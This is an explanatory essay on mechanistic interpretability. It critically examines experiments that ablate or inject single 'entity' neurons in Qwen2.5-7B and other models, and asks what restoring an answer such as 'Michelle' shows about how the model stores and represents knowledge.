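# What a single answer-restoring neuron shows about a language model's knowledge

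## What a neuron is, and four claims a restored answer might support

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. One standard method is intervention, in which a researcher changes part of a language model while it runs and compares the output with what the model would otherwise have produced. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) applied this method to single neurons, looking for ones tied to a particular entity, meaning a named person, place, organisation or work.

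One of the researchers' test questions is "Who is the spouse of X?" The letter X takes the place of a name, so the question has no answer. The researchers first overwrite the model's internal state at X with an average taken over many entities, which in effect marks X as an entity without specifying which one. Then they set one neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2, to a value calculated from prompts that name Barack Obama. When the intervention succeeds, the model favours "Michelle", although Obama's name appears nowhere in the prompt.

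Saying that the model knows who Obama's wife is, and that the experiment has found where it stores that fact, combines several claims. To separate them, we need some idea of what a neuron does and what it means for one to cause an answer.

### From a prompt to a scored answer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer answer, the model repeats this step, adding each chosen token to the end of the text.

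Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 of them in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the Obama neuron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) usefully describes each layer as reading the vector it receives, computing something from it, and adding the result back in. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change made in layer 2 can still affect layer 27. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

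Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from one token's stream to another's. Without it, nothing placed at X could reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The second, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately and contains the neurons. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has more than 18,900 of them.

An MLP neuron is a detector paired with a write vector. The detector is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the residual stream. The model multiplies it with the stream entry by entry and sums the products, and the sum is large when the stream contains the pattern that the detector matches. A simple function then turns this sum into the neuron's activation, a single number that says how strongly the neuron fires at that token. The neuron adds its write vector to the stream, multiplied by the activation. With $x$ for the stream, $k_i$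 for the detector of neuron $i$, $v_i$ for its write vector and $f$ for the simple function, the whole MLP adds

$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Suppose a toy model's stream has only three entries, and a neuron's write vector is (0.5, −1, 2). At an activation of 3, the neuron adds (1.5, −3, 6) to the stream, and at an activation of 0 it adds nothing. It can only add multiples of its write vector.

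The best-known interpretation of this arithmetic comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They call the detectors keys and the write vectors values, and conjecture that each key detects a pattern in the text and its value promotes the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Calling the layer a memory doesn't show that it stores knowledge. The sum above describes what the layer computes under any interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the retrieval of knowledge as "one interpretation" of the layer.

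Recent models complicate the detector slightly. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain, a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B and similar models has two detectors, and its activation is the product of what they yield:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x).$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. A neuron with a negative activation subtracts a multiple of its write vector, so it is imprecise to call a neuron "on" or "off". Setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's contribution, while reversing its sign pushes the stream in the opposite direction.

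The most important distinction for what follows is between weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, including detectors and write vectors, and they stay the same for every prompt. The model computes activations anew for every token of every prompt. An injection sets a neuron's activation to a value it would not otherwise take on that input. An ablation zeroes or reverses a part's contribution to see what the model loses. Neither changes any weights. In the Obama case, the experimenter supplies the average vector at X, a choice of neuron and one number. The model then computes everything between layer 2 and "Michelle" itself, using its unchanged weights.

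It remains to say when an answer counts as restored. Reading whole generated answers is slow, so Yona and colleagues score the first token only. They take a list of acceptable answers to the question, find the token that begins each, and check whether any of these is among the five that the model rates most probable. They call this pass@5. They also use a finer measure, the probability of the likeliest acceptable first token:

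$$p_{\mathrm{ans}} = \max_{\text{answers } A} \; p(\text{first token of } A \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Both measures take little compute and are repeatable, but passing them requires less than the word "answer" suggests. A correct token passes even in fourth place, although a model that always prints its top choice would print something else. "Michelle" is also the first name of many people other than Michelle Obama. "The model now favours 'Michelle'" therefore describes a ranking of next tokens, and a longer answer might or might not identify the right person.

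### Sufficient and necessary, against a background

When someone flips a switch and a lamp comes on, the flip was sufficient only because the bulb worked, the wiring was sound and the power was on. The switch may not be necessary, either. If a second switch, wired in parallel, is already closed, the lamp stays lit whether the first is open or closed. If the two are wired in series, each is necessary, because opening either one puts the lamp out, but neither is sufficient alone, because closing one has no effect while the other is open.

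Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point about language models. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. If a researcher copies a value from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it, and the behaviour returns, the value was sufficient to restore it. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original value was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other, as the two switches show, and both hold only for the kinds of prompt tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives redundancy as one reason to combine patching with ablation, since several circuits may be able to do the same job.

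A component can also be sufficient to restore an answer while being only a small part of the mechanism that produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the score of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", even though the neuron normally wouldn't fire without the head. In this example the neuron is the last step, whereas a neuron in layer 2 of 28 is near the start, and much of what produces the answer must come after it.

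The field's formal definitions can hide this dependence on the rest of the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. No neuron could literally meet the second condition, because a network produces no text when all but one of its neurons are silent. The survey goes on to describe a less demanding test, in which researchers patch the component into a run that lacks the relevant information, leave everything else working, and see whether the behaviour emerges.

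Philosophers have long had terms for the milder notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) recounts that John Stuart Mill reserved the word "cause" for all the factors that together suffice for an effect, including the absence of anything that would prevent it. Ordinary speech is less demanding, and Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) analyzes what it means. In his example, investigators blame a house fire on a short circuit, though they know that it would have done nothing without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler overhead, and that an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house down. They mean, roughly, that the short circuit was necessary and sufficient in the circumstances: it was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that sufficed for the fire, and no other such set was present.

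Mackie adds that a causal claim always belongs to a field, the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make the difference. Anything that is the same throughout the field cannot be the cause, even if the effect depends on it. The switch explains why a lamp came on at eight and not at seven, but the bulb may explain why that lamp lights when switched on and the one beside it does not. In the Obama experiment, the field is the set of runs of one trained model on one question, with the average vector already at X. The neuron's setting separates the runs that yield "Michelle" from those that do not. The model's weights are identical in all of those runs, so comparing the runs cannot identify them as a cause, even though the model could not produce "Michelle" without them.

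### Four claims

A restored answer invites at least four conclusions, given here in rising order of how much they assert.

1. The control claim: setting this neuron changes the model's answers about the entity.
2. The storage claim: the facts restored are held in the model's weights.
3. The representation claim: the neuron stands for the entity in the model's own processing.
4. The knowledge claim: the model knows the facts about the entity.

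The order is rough, because the third claim does not strictly imply the second. A neuron could stand for Obama in a model that had learned nothing else about him.

Control does not imply storage, because an intervention can raise the score of the right word for the wrong reason. A neuron might generally promote tokens that often occur near Obama's name, which would raise the score of "Michelle" whether or not the question was about a spouse. The model's weights as a whole may also store a fact that this neuron's own weights do not. And a failure to answer is poor evidence that the fact is missing, since a model can contain information without producing it. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of naming failures in small language models, sets out to test this possibility.

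To move from saying that a neuron stores knowledge to saying that it represents a concept, we need to know how it behaves when no experimenter intervenes. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for the colour blue, which should fire at the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and shift the output towards or away from blue things when someone manipulates it. An injection tests only the last of these conditions. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and such a neuron could restore answers about Obama without representing any particular concept.

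On most philosophical accounts, knowledge requires more than a true record and a way to reach it. A library's index card stands for a book, for example, but nobody credits the card or the cabinet with knowing what the book contains. The extra conditions concern the model as a whole, so no single neuron can show whether the model meets them.

### Recognising a name and recalling facts

"The model knows Obama" is also ambiguous because it could mean that the model recognizes the name as familiar or that it recalls facts about him. People often recognize a name and feel sure they have heard it before, but can't recall anything about the person it belongs to.

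Some researchers measure recognition of an entity separately from knowledge of facts about it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), which examines how models label texts about public figures, first tests whether a model recognises a name. For recognised names, it then checks attributes such as age and country of residence against Wikidata. It includes made-up names as controls, because a positive answer is weak evidence of recognition if the model would give the same answer about a person who does not exist. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), about a family of Polish models, contrasts familiarity with factual reliability, by which it means "answering about familiar entities without invented decorations".

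A model can also have a separate internal signal for recognition. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looks for "known entity" and "unknown entity" features that work across people, places and other types. It uses sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a model's activations as a small number of active features. A "known entity" feature would be active for both Barack Obama and Paris. It would mark the name as familiar without identifying the entity, so it could not by itself select "Michelle".

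Papers use these terms differently. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses "recognition" to mean recall, since it credits a model only when the answer contains at least one specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the prompt. Excluding guessable facts is sensible because a first name alone often reveals a person's gender.

The prompt in the Obama experiment contains no name to recognise. If the restored answer is evidence of either recognition or recall, it is evidence of recall, and only of recall that starts after the point where the model would normally have identified the person from the text. The neuron may well take part in recognition when the name is present, but testing this requires measuring its activity on prompts with and without the name.

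## Experiments that switch a single entity neuron on or off

Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons, and its weights don't label which ones relate to a particular entity. Yona and colleagues therefore had to search for the neurons of 200 entities before they could test what those neurons do. For Barack Obama, they found neuron 10,941 in layer 2. They call a neuron an "entity cell" if it fires steadily for one entity and affects answers about it. The term is modeled on the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

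Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often prefer to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs", which means roughly that researchers can account for a model's behaviour with about as few neurons as SAE features. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about some 20 hours of exploratory experiments on the model Gemma-2-2B, concludes more tentatively that sparse features help but are not strictly necessary for limited causal work. It is therefore reasonable to search among neurons, though neither result implies that any particular entity has its own neuron.

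### How the search picks a neuron

The researchers chose 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions and answers derived from Wikidata. They started with countries, cities and widely known people, then added other entities in order of popularity, keeping only those with at least two questions. The list has 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other things, many of them films.

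For each entity they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. Raw activations are hard to compare, because some neurons take large values on almost any text. The researchers therefore standardised them. They ran 399 generic prompts, computed each neuron's mean and standard deviation over those prompts, and expressed every later activation as a number of standard deviations from the mean. With $z$ for this standardised activation, the stability score of a neuron is

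$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the prompts about one entity. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

In an invented example with two prompts, one neuron has standardised activations of 8.0 and 8.1. Their mean is 8.05 and their standard deviation is 0.05, so the neuron scores 64.8 / 0.05, or about 1,296. Another neuron has activations of 20 and 24, with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 2, so it scores 484 / 2 = 242. The steadier neuron scores more than five times as high, although the other fires nearly three times as strongly.

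Yona and colleagues also report using two prompts in their search, even though their templates cover 100 attributes. They acknowledge that this can make the result for an individual entity unstable. With only two values, the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so a neuron can score very highly because its two values happen to be close. A neuron with activations of 1.000 and 1.001 would score about 2,000, higher than both neurons in the example. Some such coincidences are almost certain among half a million neurons.

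Coincidence can't explain most of the results, though, because neurons that won by chance would be scattered across the model. Layers 0 to 5 contain 99% of the winning neurons, compared with the roughly 21% they would contain if the winners were spread evenly over all 28 layers. Yona and colleagues suggest that the early layers map different written forms of a name to a single identity, which later layers use.

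I see no reason to reject that explanation, but the scoring method would produce the same pattern. In the first few layers, attention has moved little information from the rest of the prompt to the name. The neurons there receive nearly the same input whether the prompt begins "The origin of" or "The role of", so their activations vary little. A score that divides by variation across prompts will therefore tend to pick early neurons for any word. Running the same search on ordinary nouns would show how much of the concentration is specific to entities.

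### Reversing the neuron's sign

A neuron may fire consistently without affecting the model's answers, so the next experiment tests whether changing the neuron's activation changes the answers. The researchers multiply the activation by a number α at every token of the prompt, lowering α from 1 to −3 in 20 steps. At 1 the activation is unchanged, at 0 the neuron contributes nothing, and at −3 it contributes three times its usual amount in the opposite direction.

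The recall score is based on the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Normal performance is 1.0, and the low reference point comes from replacing the entity's name with names the model has not seen. Setting α = −3 for the Obama neuron lowers the score for questions about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for questions about Donald Trump, the comparison, falls only to 0.996.

The 0.123 is a position on a logarithmic scale, not the share of answers the model still gets right. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.37 with Obama's name in place and 0.00012 with an unfamiliar name. If 0 on the scale is the log probability with the unfamiliar name and 1 is the log probability with Obama's name, 0.123 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0003, so the model has lost nearly all the probability that Obama's name added to the correct answer.

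The same procedure, applied to all 200 entities, serves as a filter. A neuron passes if it is in an early layer and reversing it substantially reduces recall of its entity without making the model's output collapse. Neurons for 131 of the 200 entities pass: 26 of the 48 people, 56 of the 82 places, 4 of the 6 organisations and 45 of the 64 others. The neurons for some famous entities fail, including those for Italy, Mexico, New York and George Washington.

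Yona and colleagues present this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But reversing a neuron changes the stream much more than removing it would. The toy neuron described earlier normally adds (1.5, −3, 6) to the stream. Multiplying its activation by −3 makes it add (−4.5, 9, −18), which moves the stream four times as far from its normal state as removal would. Later layers may then receive a pattern that no ordinary text produces, and a failure to answer might be due more to that pattern than to the loss of the neuron.

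Recall at α = 0 would be more informative. If recall of Obama drops sharply there, the model depends on this neuron. If recall barely changes until α is well below zero, other parts of the model can identify Obama without the neuron, and reversing it overrides them. The researchers plot the whole sweep but give a number only for α = −3.

The comparison with Trump is also limited, because multiplying an activation that is close to zero leaves it close to zero. If the Obama neuron barely activates when the prompt names Trump, the intervention hardly changes anything in that run, and we should expect a score of 0.996. The result shows that the neuron is selective, but not that the reversed write vector damages only facts about Obama. Testing that would require adding the same vector to the residual stream on a prompt about Trump. It would also help to reverse another neuron that fires just as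 strongly at Obama's name, to see whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect.

### Putting the neuron's value at a placeholder

Injection works in the other direction, by supplying the neuron's activation where the name is missing. For each question, the procedure is as follows.

1. Ask the question with the entity's name in it and record the probability of the correct answer.
2. Replace the name with X and ask again, without intervening.
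3. Ask a third time, and at X set all the neurons in the chosen layer to their average activations over many entities.
4. In the same run, overwrite one of those activations, the one belonging to the entity's neuron.
5. Let the remaining layers run normally, and score the next token.

The value in step 4 is

$$a = m + \alpha\,(v - m),$$

where $m$ is the neuron's average over entities and $v$ is its activation when the prompt names the entity. (This α is a different quantity from the multiplier in the ablation experiment.) At α = 1 the formula gives exactly $v$, so the neuron takes the value that the name would have produced. Larger values extrapolate. If $m$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 3, then α = 8 sets the neuron to 20.5 and α = 200 sets it to 500.5. The researchers try nine settings for each entity (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 200) and report the one that works best.

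One control uses only the average activations. The other adds a "wrong cell", the neuron that the search found for a different entity.

The test uses 262 questions, two for each of the 131 entities that passed the ablation filter. When the name is present, the model's top five tokens include an acceptable first token for 109 questions (41.6%). On those 109, injecting the correct neuron brings an acceptable token into the top five for 69 questions (63.3%), while each of the controls does so for two (1.8%).

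A gap this large is not sampling error, and the control claim is very likely true for these entities. The average activations contribute almost nothing by themselves, so marking X as an entity of some kind isn't enough. Another entity's neuron doesn't help either, so it's unlikely that just any strong disturbance at X would work. The result still depends on the average activations being present. Yona and colleagues describe the injection as moving away from a typical entity, and don't suggest that one neuron could build an entity from nothing.

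They interpret the neurons as access points, which direct the model towards a particular entity while circuits elsewhere supply the facts. This is plausible because a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector. If neuron 10,941 restores the model's answers about both Obama's wife and his birthplace, something else must use the question to choose between them.

Turning a single neuron up or down gives no way to choose which facts about an entity change and which stay the same, as a small experiment in the paper's appendix illustrates. The researchers wanted the model to name a different spouse for Obama while keeping his birthplace, party, daughters and vice president. They used an optimiser to find a vector of changes to add at Obama's name, rather than adjusting the neuron. They trained the vector on four prompts about his wife and penalised any effect on six other facts.

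However, two questions per entity give only weak evidence that the question determines which answer the model gives. Two questions can easily have the same answer. "Which country is Paris in?" and "Which country is Paris the capital of?" are both answered by "France", so a neuron that merely raised the score of "France" would pass on both. A more convincing test would inject one neuron under many different questions and check that each answer's score rises only for the questions it answers.

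### What the 63.3% is a percentage of

The headline figure excludes the 153 questions that the model gets wrong even when it is given the name. If the model can't answer a question about Obama when given his name, its failure after injection isn't evidence about the Obama neuron. The remaining questions measure how well the neuron can substitute for the name.

The 69 restored answers are 26% of all 262 questions, though injection might also bring out a few answers that the name does not. The researchers report its success only for the 109 questions that the model already answered correctly when it saw the name. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the neuron can reveal hidden knowledge, meaning facts that the model has stored but fails to produce when asked normally.

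The entities were also selected, since the injection test includes only those with a successful ablation result. One sentence in the paper's methods describes this filter as a comparison between injection and its controls, which would make the injection result circular. But 57 of the 131 entities that passed the filter failed the paper's injection criterion, so success at injection cannot have been required for inclusion.

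That criterion is for a separate set of figures, which count entities instead of questions. For each entity, the researchers take the average probability of the correct answers under injection and divide it by the average when the name is present. The entity passes if this ratio is at least 0.30 and at least 0.05 higher than the corresponding ratios without injection and with the wrong cell. With a single neuron, 74 of the 131 entities pass. Elsewhere the paper gives a count of 41 out of 79.

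The 79 are probably the entities for which the model answers at least one of the two questions correctly when it sees the name, which would fit the total of 109 answerable questions. If both counts use the same criterion, the remaining 33 successes come from 52 entities for which the model gets neither question right. These entities can still count as successes because the criterion is a ratio. An answer with a probability of 0.001 when the name is present and 0.0004 under injection has a ratio of 0.4 and can pass, even though the model wouldn't produce it in either case. The 41 of 79 is therefore the better measure of how often one neuron restores an answer the model could give.

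Injecting extra neurons hardly helps on either count. Using several of the top-ranked neurons instead of one raises the counts from 41 to 42 and from 74 to 75, and the same entity accounts for both increases. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that one neuron is usually enough. It could also mean that the search is poor at finding the second and third neurons that matter, since it ranks all of them by the same stability score.

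### Picking the best setting

The researchers chose α separately for each entity to make the test sensitive, and they acknowledge that this makes the result look better than it would with a single α fixed in advance. They name testing a fixed α as an important next step. Until someone does that, we don't know how far the 63.3% would fall.

The size of α also matters because at α = 1 the neuron takes a value that the entity's name produces, whereas at 200 it may take one that no text produces. Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that such large edits may activate pathways that the model does not ordinarily use. The 63.3% pools entities whose best setting was 1 with any whose best setting was 200. Breaking the figure down by α would take no extra work and would reveal much more about how the model normally works.

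The comparison may also be unfair, because Yona and colleagues do not say whether the wrong-cell control got its own search over the nine settings. If it had only one attempt at each question while the correct neuron had nine, some of the gap would come from the extra attempts.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't account for much of it. If the wrong cell has a 1.8% chance of passing at any one setting, and the nine settings are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.982⁹, or about 15%, which is still far below 63.3%. The settings are not independent, which would probably lower the figure, but accidental success might be more likely at large values of α, which would raise it. I expect a properly matched control to narrow the gap without closing it.

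First-token scoring makes all of these numbers somewhat uncertain, since the right first token may not lead to the right answer. The researchers note that the measure can reflect lexical priming, in which a word becomes more likely merely because related words are active, and can also understate what a model can say over several tokens. Letting the model write a full sentence after the injection would settle many of the doubtful cases, and with only 109 questions, a person could read every answer.

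### The same search in other models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Repeating the search in this model gives the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, including Obama, and 123 neurons pass the ablation filter. Instruction tuning therefore leaves the neurons largely in place. The result is weak evidence that entity cells are a general phenomenon, because the two models share most of their training.

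Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same developer, is a more independent test, and the results are mixed. The top neurons are again mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities both pass the ablation filter and get a correct answer when the name is present. The neuron for Obama responds weakly to injection. The comparison of Obama with Trump is noisy in this model, so the researchers show London and Paris instead, which separate more cleanly. Because they chose this pair for its clarity, it isn't evidence of how typical the effect is.

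The counts are even lower for models from four other families. The table gives entity-level counts with up to five neurons injected, so the figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 75 rather than 74.

| Model | Pass the ablation filter, of 200 | Of those, pass injection | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
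| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

OLMo-7B has the best result of the four, but even there the ablation is less selective, reducing recall of both the target and the comparison entity. The top neurons in these families also tend to be deeper and spread over more layers.

Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may be responsible. Another possibility is that the other models identify entities with a combination of neurons, which a search for the single steadiest neuron would miss. Llama-3.1-8B can also answer questions about famous people and places, yet one to five neurons can restore its answers for almost no entities. A model evidently doesn't need an entity cell to recall facts about an entity. The evidence supports the control claim well for a substantial minority of popular entities in one model, but much less well elsewhere.

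### An entity or its last word

The control claim can be true of a neuron that responds to a word rather than to the person or place it refers to. The two are almost impossible to tell apart for an unusual name such as "Obama", because nearly every text that contains the word is about the same family. Yona and colleagues try to separate them by changing how the name is written and repeating the search. For most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama", the search finds the same neuron, number 10,941 in layer 2. "FBI" and the agency's full name also share a top neuron, as do versions of "Paris" in several scripts.

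Misspellings are weak evidence if they leave "Obama" mostly intact at the end. The other two cases are stronger evidence because "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" share no words, and "Paris" in another script consists of entirely different tokens. A neuron that detected one particular string could not be the top match for all of these variants, so at least some of the neurons respond to something more abstract.

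However, these three case studies all come from one model. In the four other families, the top neuron stays the same in only 30% to 50% of such tests. Greater stability across spellings also doesn't correspond to greater causal influence. Llama-3.1-8B has the highest stability of the four, at 50%, but is tied for the lowest success rate at injection, while OLMo-7B has the highest success rate and a stability of only 30%.

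The paper's full list of neurons provides evidence in the other direction. The ancient city of Troy has the same top neuron as Helen of Troy. Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. The two names in each pair end with the same word, and the search uses activations at the last token of the name.

Some of these pairs are more damaging than others. Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably the same country at different times, and many questions about them have the same answer. Helen of Troy fails the ablation filter, so reversing the Troy neuron evidently did not cause the required loss of recall about her. The search picked the wrong neuron for her, and the filter excluded it. But the Japan neuron passes the filter under both names, and if one neuron serves two entries on the list, its activation alone can't identify which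 of them a question is about.

Mexico and New Mexico also end with the same word, but their top neurons are in different layers, which suggests that the search doesn't just find a detector for the last word. "New" seems to make a difference where "Helen of" does not, perhaps because "New Mexico" is so common that early layers represent it as a unit. The entries "Jesus" and "Jesus in Islam" concern the same person and both pass the filter, but they have different neurons.

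*On Entity Identification in Language Models* distinguishes variability, where one entity has several names, from ambiguity, where one name could refer to several entities. A model has to handle both, but the spelling tests address only variability. The paper examined how well the internal representations of five language models group mentions of the same entity and separate mentions of different ones, and found scores of 0.66 to 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. It also found that information about entities occupies a low-dimensional part of the representation. A model could therefore distinguish Troy from Helen of Troy by a combination of directions, even though the steadiest single neuron is the same for both.

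The 200 entities include *Up*, *Cars*, *Friends*, *Rent* and *Seven*, whose titles are also ordinary words, and the neurons for all five pass the ablation filter. The search prompts have the form "The origin of Up", where only the capital letter indicates that "Up" is a film. The neuron that fires most steadily on such prompts may well be one for the word "up". Reversing it would still damage answers about the film, because the model has to process the title to answer. The neuron would then pass the filter as an entity cell even though it detects a word.

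Research on ordinary words suggests that this is a real risk. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) looked for neurons that fire consistently for a given word and more strongly for it than for other words, which is close to what the stability score selects. They then compared each neuron's activations across different meanings of the word, such as a bank that lends money and a river bank. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 67.3% of these neurons hardly distinguished between the meanings, and only 0.1% distinguished them sharply. Word form also had the most influence in early layers. A measure that is positive when a shared word produces more overlap between neurons than a shared meaning does fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2.

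Ait Hou and Hwa studied common nouns and verbs, so their percentages may not apply to the names of people and cities in a newer model. A detector of word form alone also could not produce as much overlap between languages as Yona and colleagues found for Paris. On present evidence, an entity cell is probably best described as a detector for a familiar name, which can include several spellings and a little of the preceding context.

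A name shared by two well-known entities would directly test whether a neuron stands for the name or the entity. Paris, for example, is both the French capital and the Trojan prince who carried off Helen in Greek myth. If the Paris neuron fires just as strongly in a sentence about the prince, and reversing it damages answers about him as much as answers about the city, then the neuron stands for the name. If it doesn't fire for the prince but does fire for the city in every script, the case that it stands for an entity would be much stronger.

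## What theory says a restored answer can establish

When an injection brings back "Michelle", the link between Obama and his wife must be somewhere in the edited run. The prompt names nobody, so the link must be in one or more of three other places: the number the experimenter gives the neuron, the neuron's write vector, and the weights of the later layers, which combine the stream at X with the rest of the question.

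### One setting, several answers

The easiest source of the answer to rule out is the number the neuron is set to, which selects an entity but doesn't contain the answer. Yona and colleagues choose one setting per entity, so if the model favours "Michelle" for one question about an entity and "Hawaii" for another, the difference must come from the wording of the question and the weights that process it.

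The experimenter's choices could still supply some information. Picking one neuron out of about 530,000 conveys a good deal, but it identifies Obama much as his name would, because the search uses only activations at the word "Obama" and no answers. The choice among nine settings does depend on the answers, but at most it lets the experimenter keep the best of nine outputs, which is far too little freedom to single out "Michelle" in a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens.

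The link must therefore be in the weights, and the experiment supports the storage claim for the model as a whole. This support depends on the premise that one setting of the neuron yields different answers to different questions, and two questions per entity hardly test that premise. If the neuron promoted "Michelle" after every question, the experiment would show only that the weights associate two names.

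The write vector is part of the weights, so it might store some of the facts. It could be a label that later layers have learned to convert into facts about Obama. Or it could contain separate components for attributes such as his nationality and profession, so that later layers only have to pick the relevant one. A write vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries, which is enough for either. Attention must carry something from X to the end of the prompt, but that could be the label, one of the attributes, or a fact that a later MLP layer has already looked up.

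Changing one component of the write vector at a time would help to decide whether the vector carries separate facts about Obama or is only a label for him. A researcher could collect the write vectors of many other entities' neurons and find the direction that best separates American entities from French ones. They would then shift Obama's write vector along that direction to a value typical of French entities, inject the neuron as before, and ask about his country, wife and profession. If the model now favours "France" but still favours "Michelle", the vector carries nationality separately from the rest. If the vector is a label, the shift should do nothing or damage all the answers together, because a direction found from other entities should not affect one fact in particular. Shifts of the same size along random directions would show how much damage to expect from any change of that size.

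The attempt in the appendix to change only Obama's spouse used a vector that an optimiser built from scratch, so its result doesn't show what training put into the neuron's own write vector.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Label and bundle predict the same result for every injection that Yona's team carried out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should describe such problems in the language of causal inference. They start from a ladder of causal questions due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the Obama neuron, its three rungs are:

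1. Association: does the neuron fire when the prompt names Obama?
2. Intervention: does setting the neuron change the answers, on average, over some set of prompts?
3. Counterfactual: on one particular run in which the model answered correctly, would it have failed if the neuron had been silent?

On the ladder of causation, evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Injection provides evidence about interventions, which are on the second rung. It therefore does not support the claim that the model answered "Michelle" because this neuron fired, which is a counterfactual claim on the third rung.

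Counterfactual claims, the third rung, are hard to test in medicine because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A language model looks like an exception, since an experimenter can rerun the identical prompt with one activation changed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stress how unusual it is that researchers know the network's full causal structure, including every parameter, and can read every variable in it. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, because such claims require a model that specifies what stays fixed. They also leave open the question of when patching gives the correct counterfactual answer. Their caution fits claims about concepts better than claims about neurons. An experimenter can rerun a prompt without neuron 10,941, but to rerun it without the concept of Obama, they must first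 establish which activations make up that concept.

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. For injection, it is the average change, over the questions tested, in the probability of a correct first token when the neuron takes its new value and the average activations are in place at X. The question "Does the neuron represent Obama?" has a different estimand, which this average change does not determine. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The label and bundle hypotheses likewise belong to one equivalence class until someone edits the write vector.

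Joshi and colleagues' case study on steering is the closest to the Obama experiment. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour, for example towards refusing requests. The researcher can control the behaviour by changing the multiple, but Joshi and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that the model's own computation uses a refusal variable. The vector might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily take, and other vectors might work just as well. The evidence would be stronger if the vector also worked on other kinds of text while affecting little else, and ideally if it combined with the model's other computations as a real variable should.

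They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read more strongly than the method supports. They acknowledge that this figure depends a lot on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

### When a sufficient part is not necessary

The parallel and series switches described earlier showed that sufficiency and necessity can come apart. Truth tables make it easier to see what injection and ablation would find in each case. Let A be the neuron and B some other part of the model, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. If the two are redundant, either is enough for the answer:

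| A | B | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

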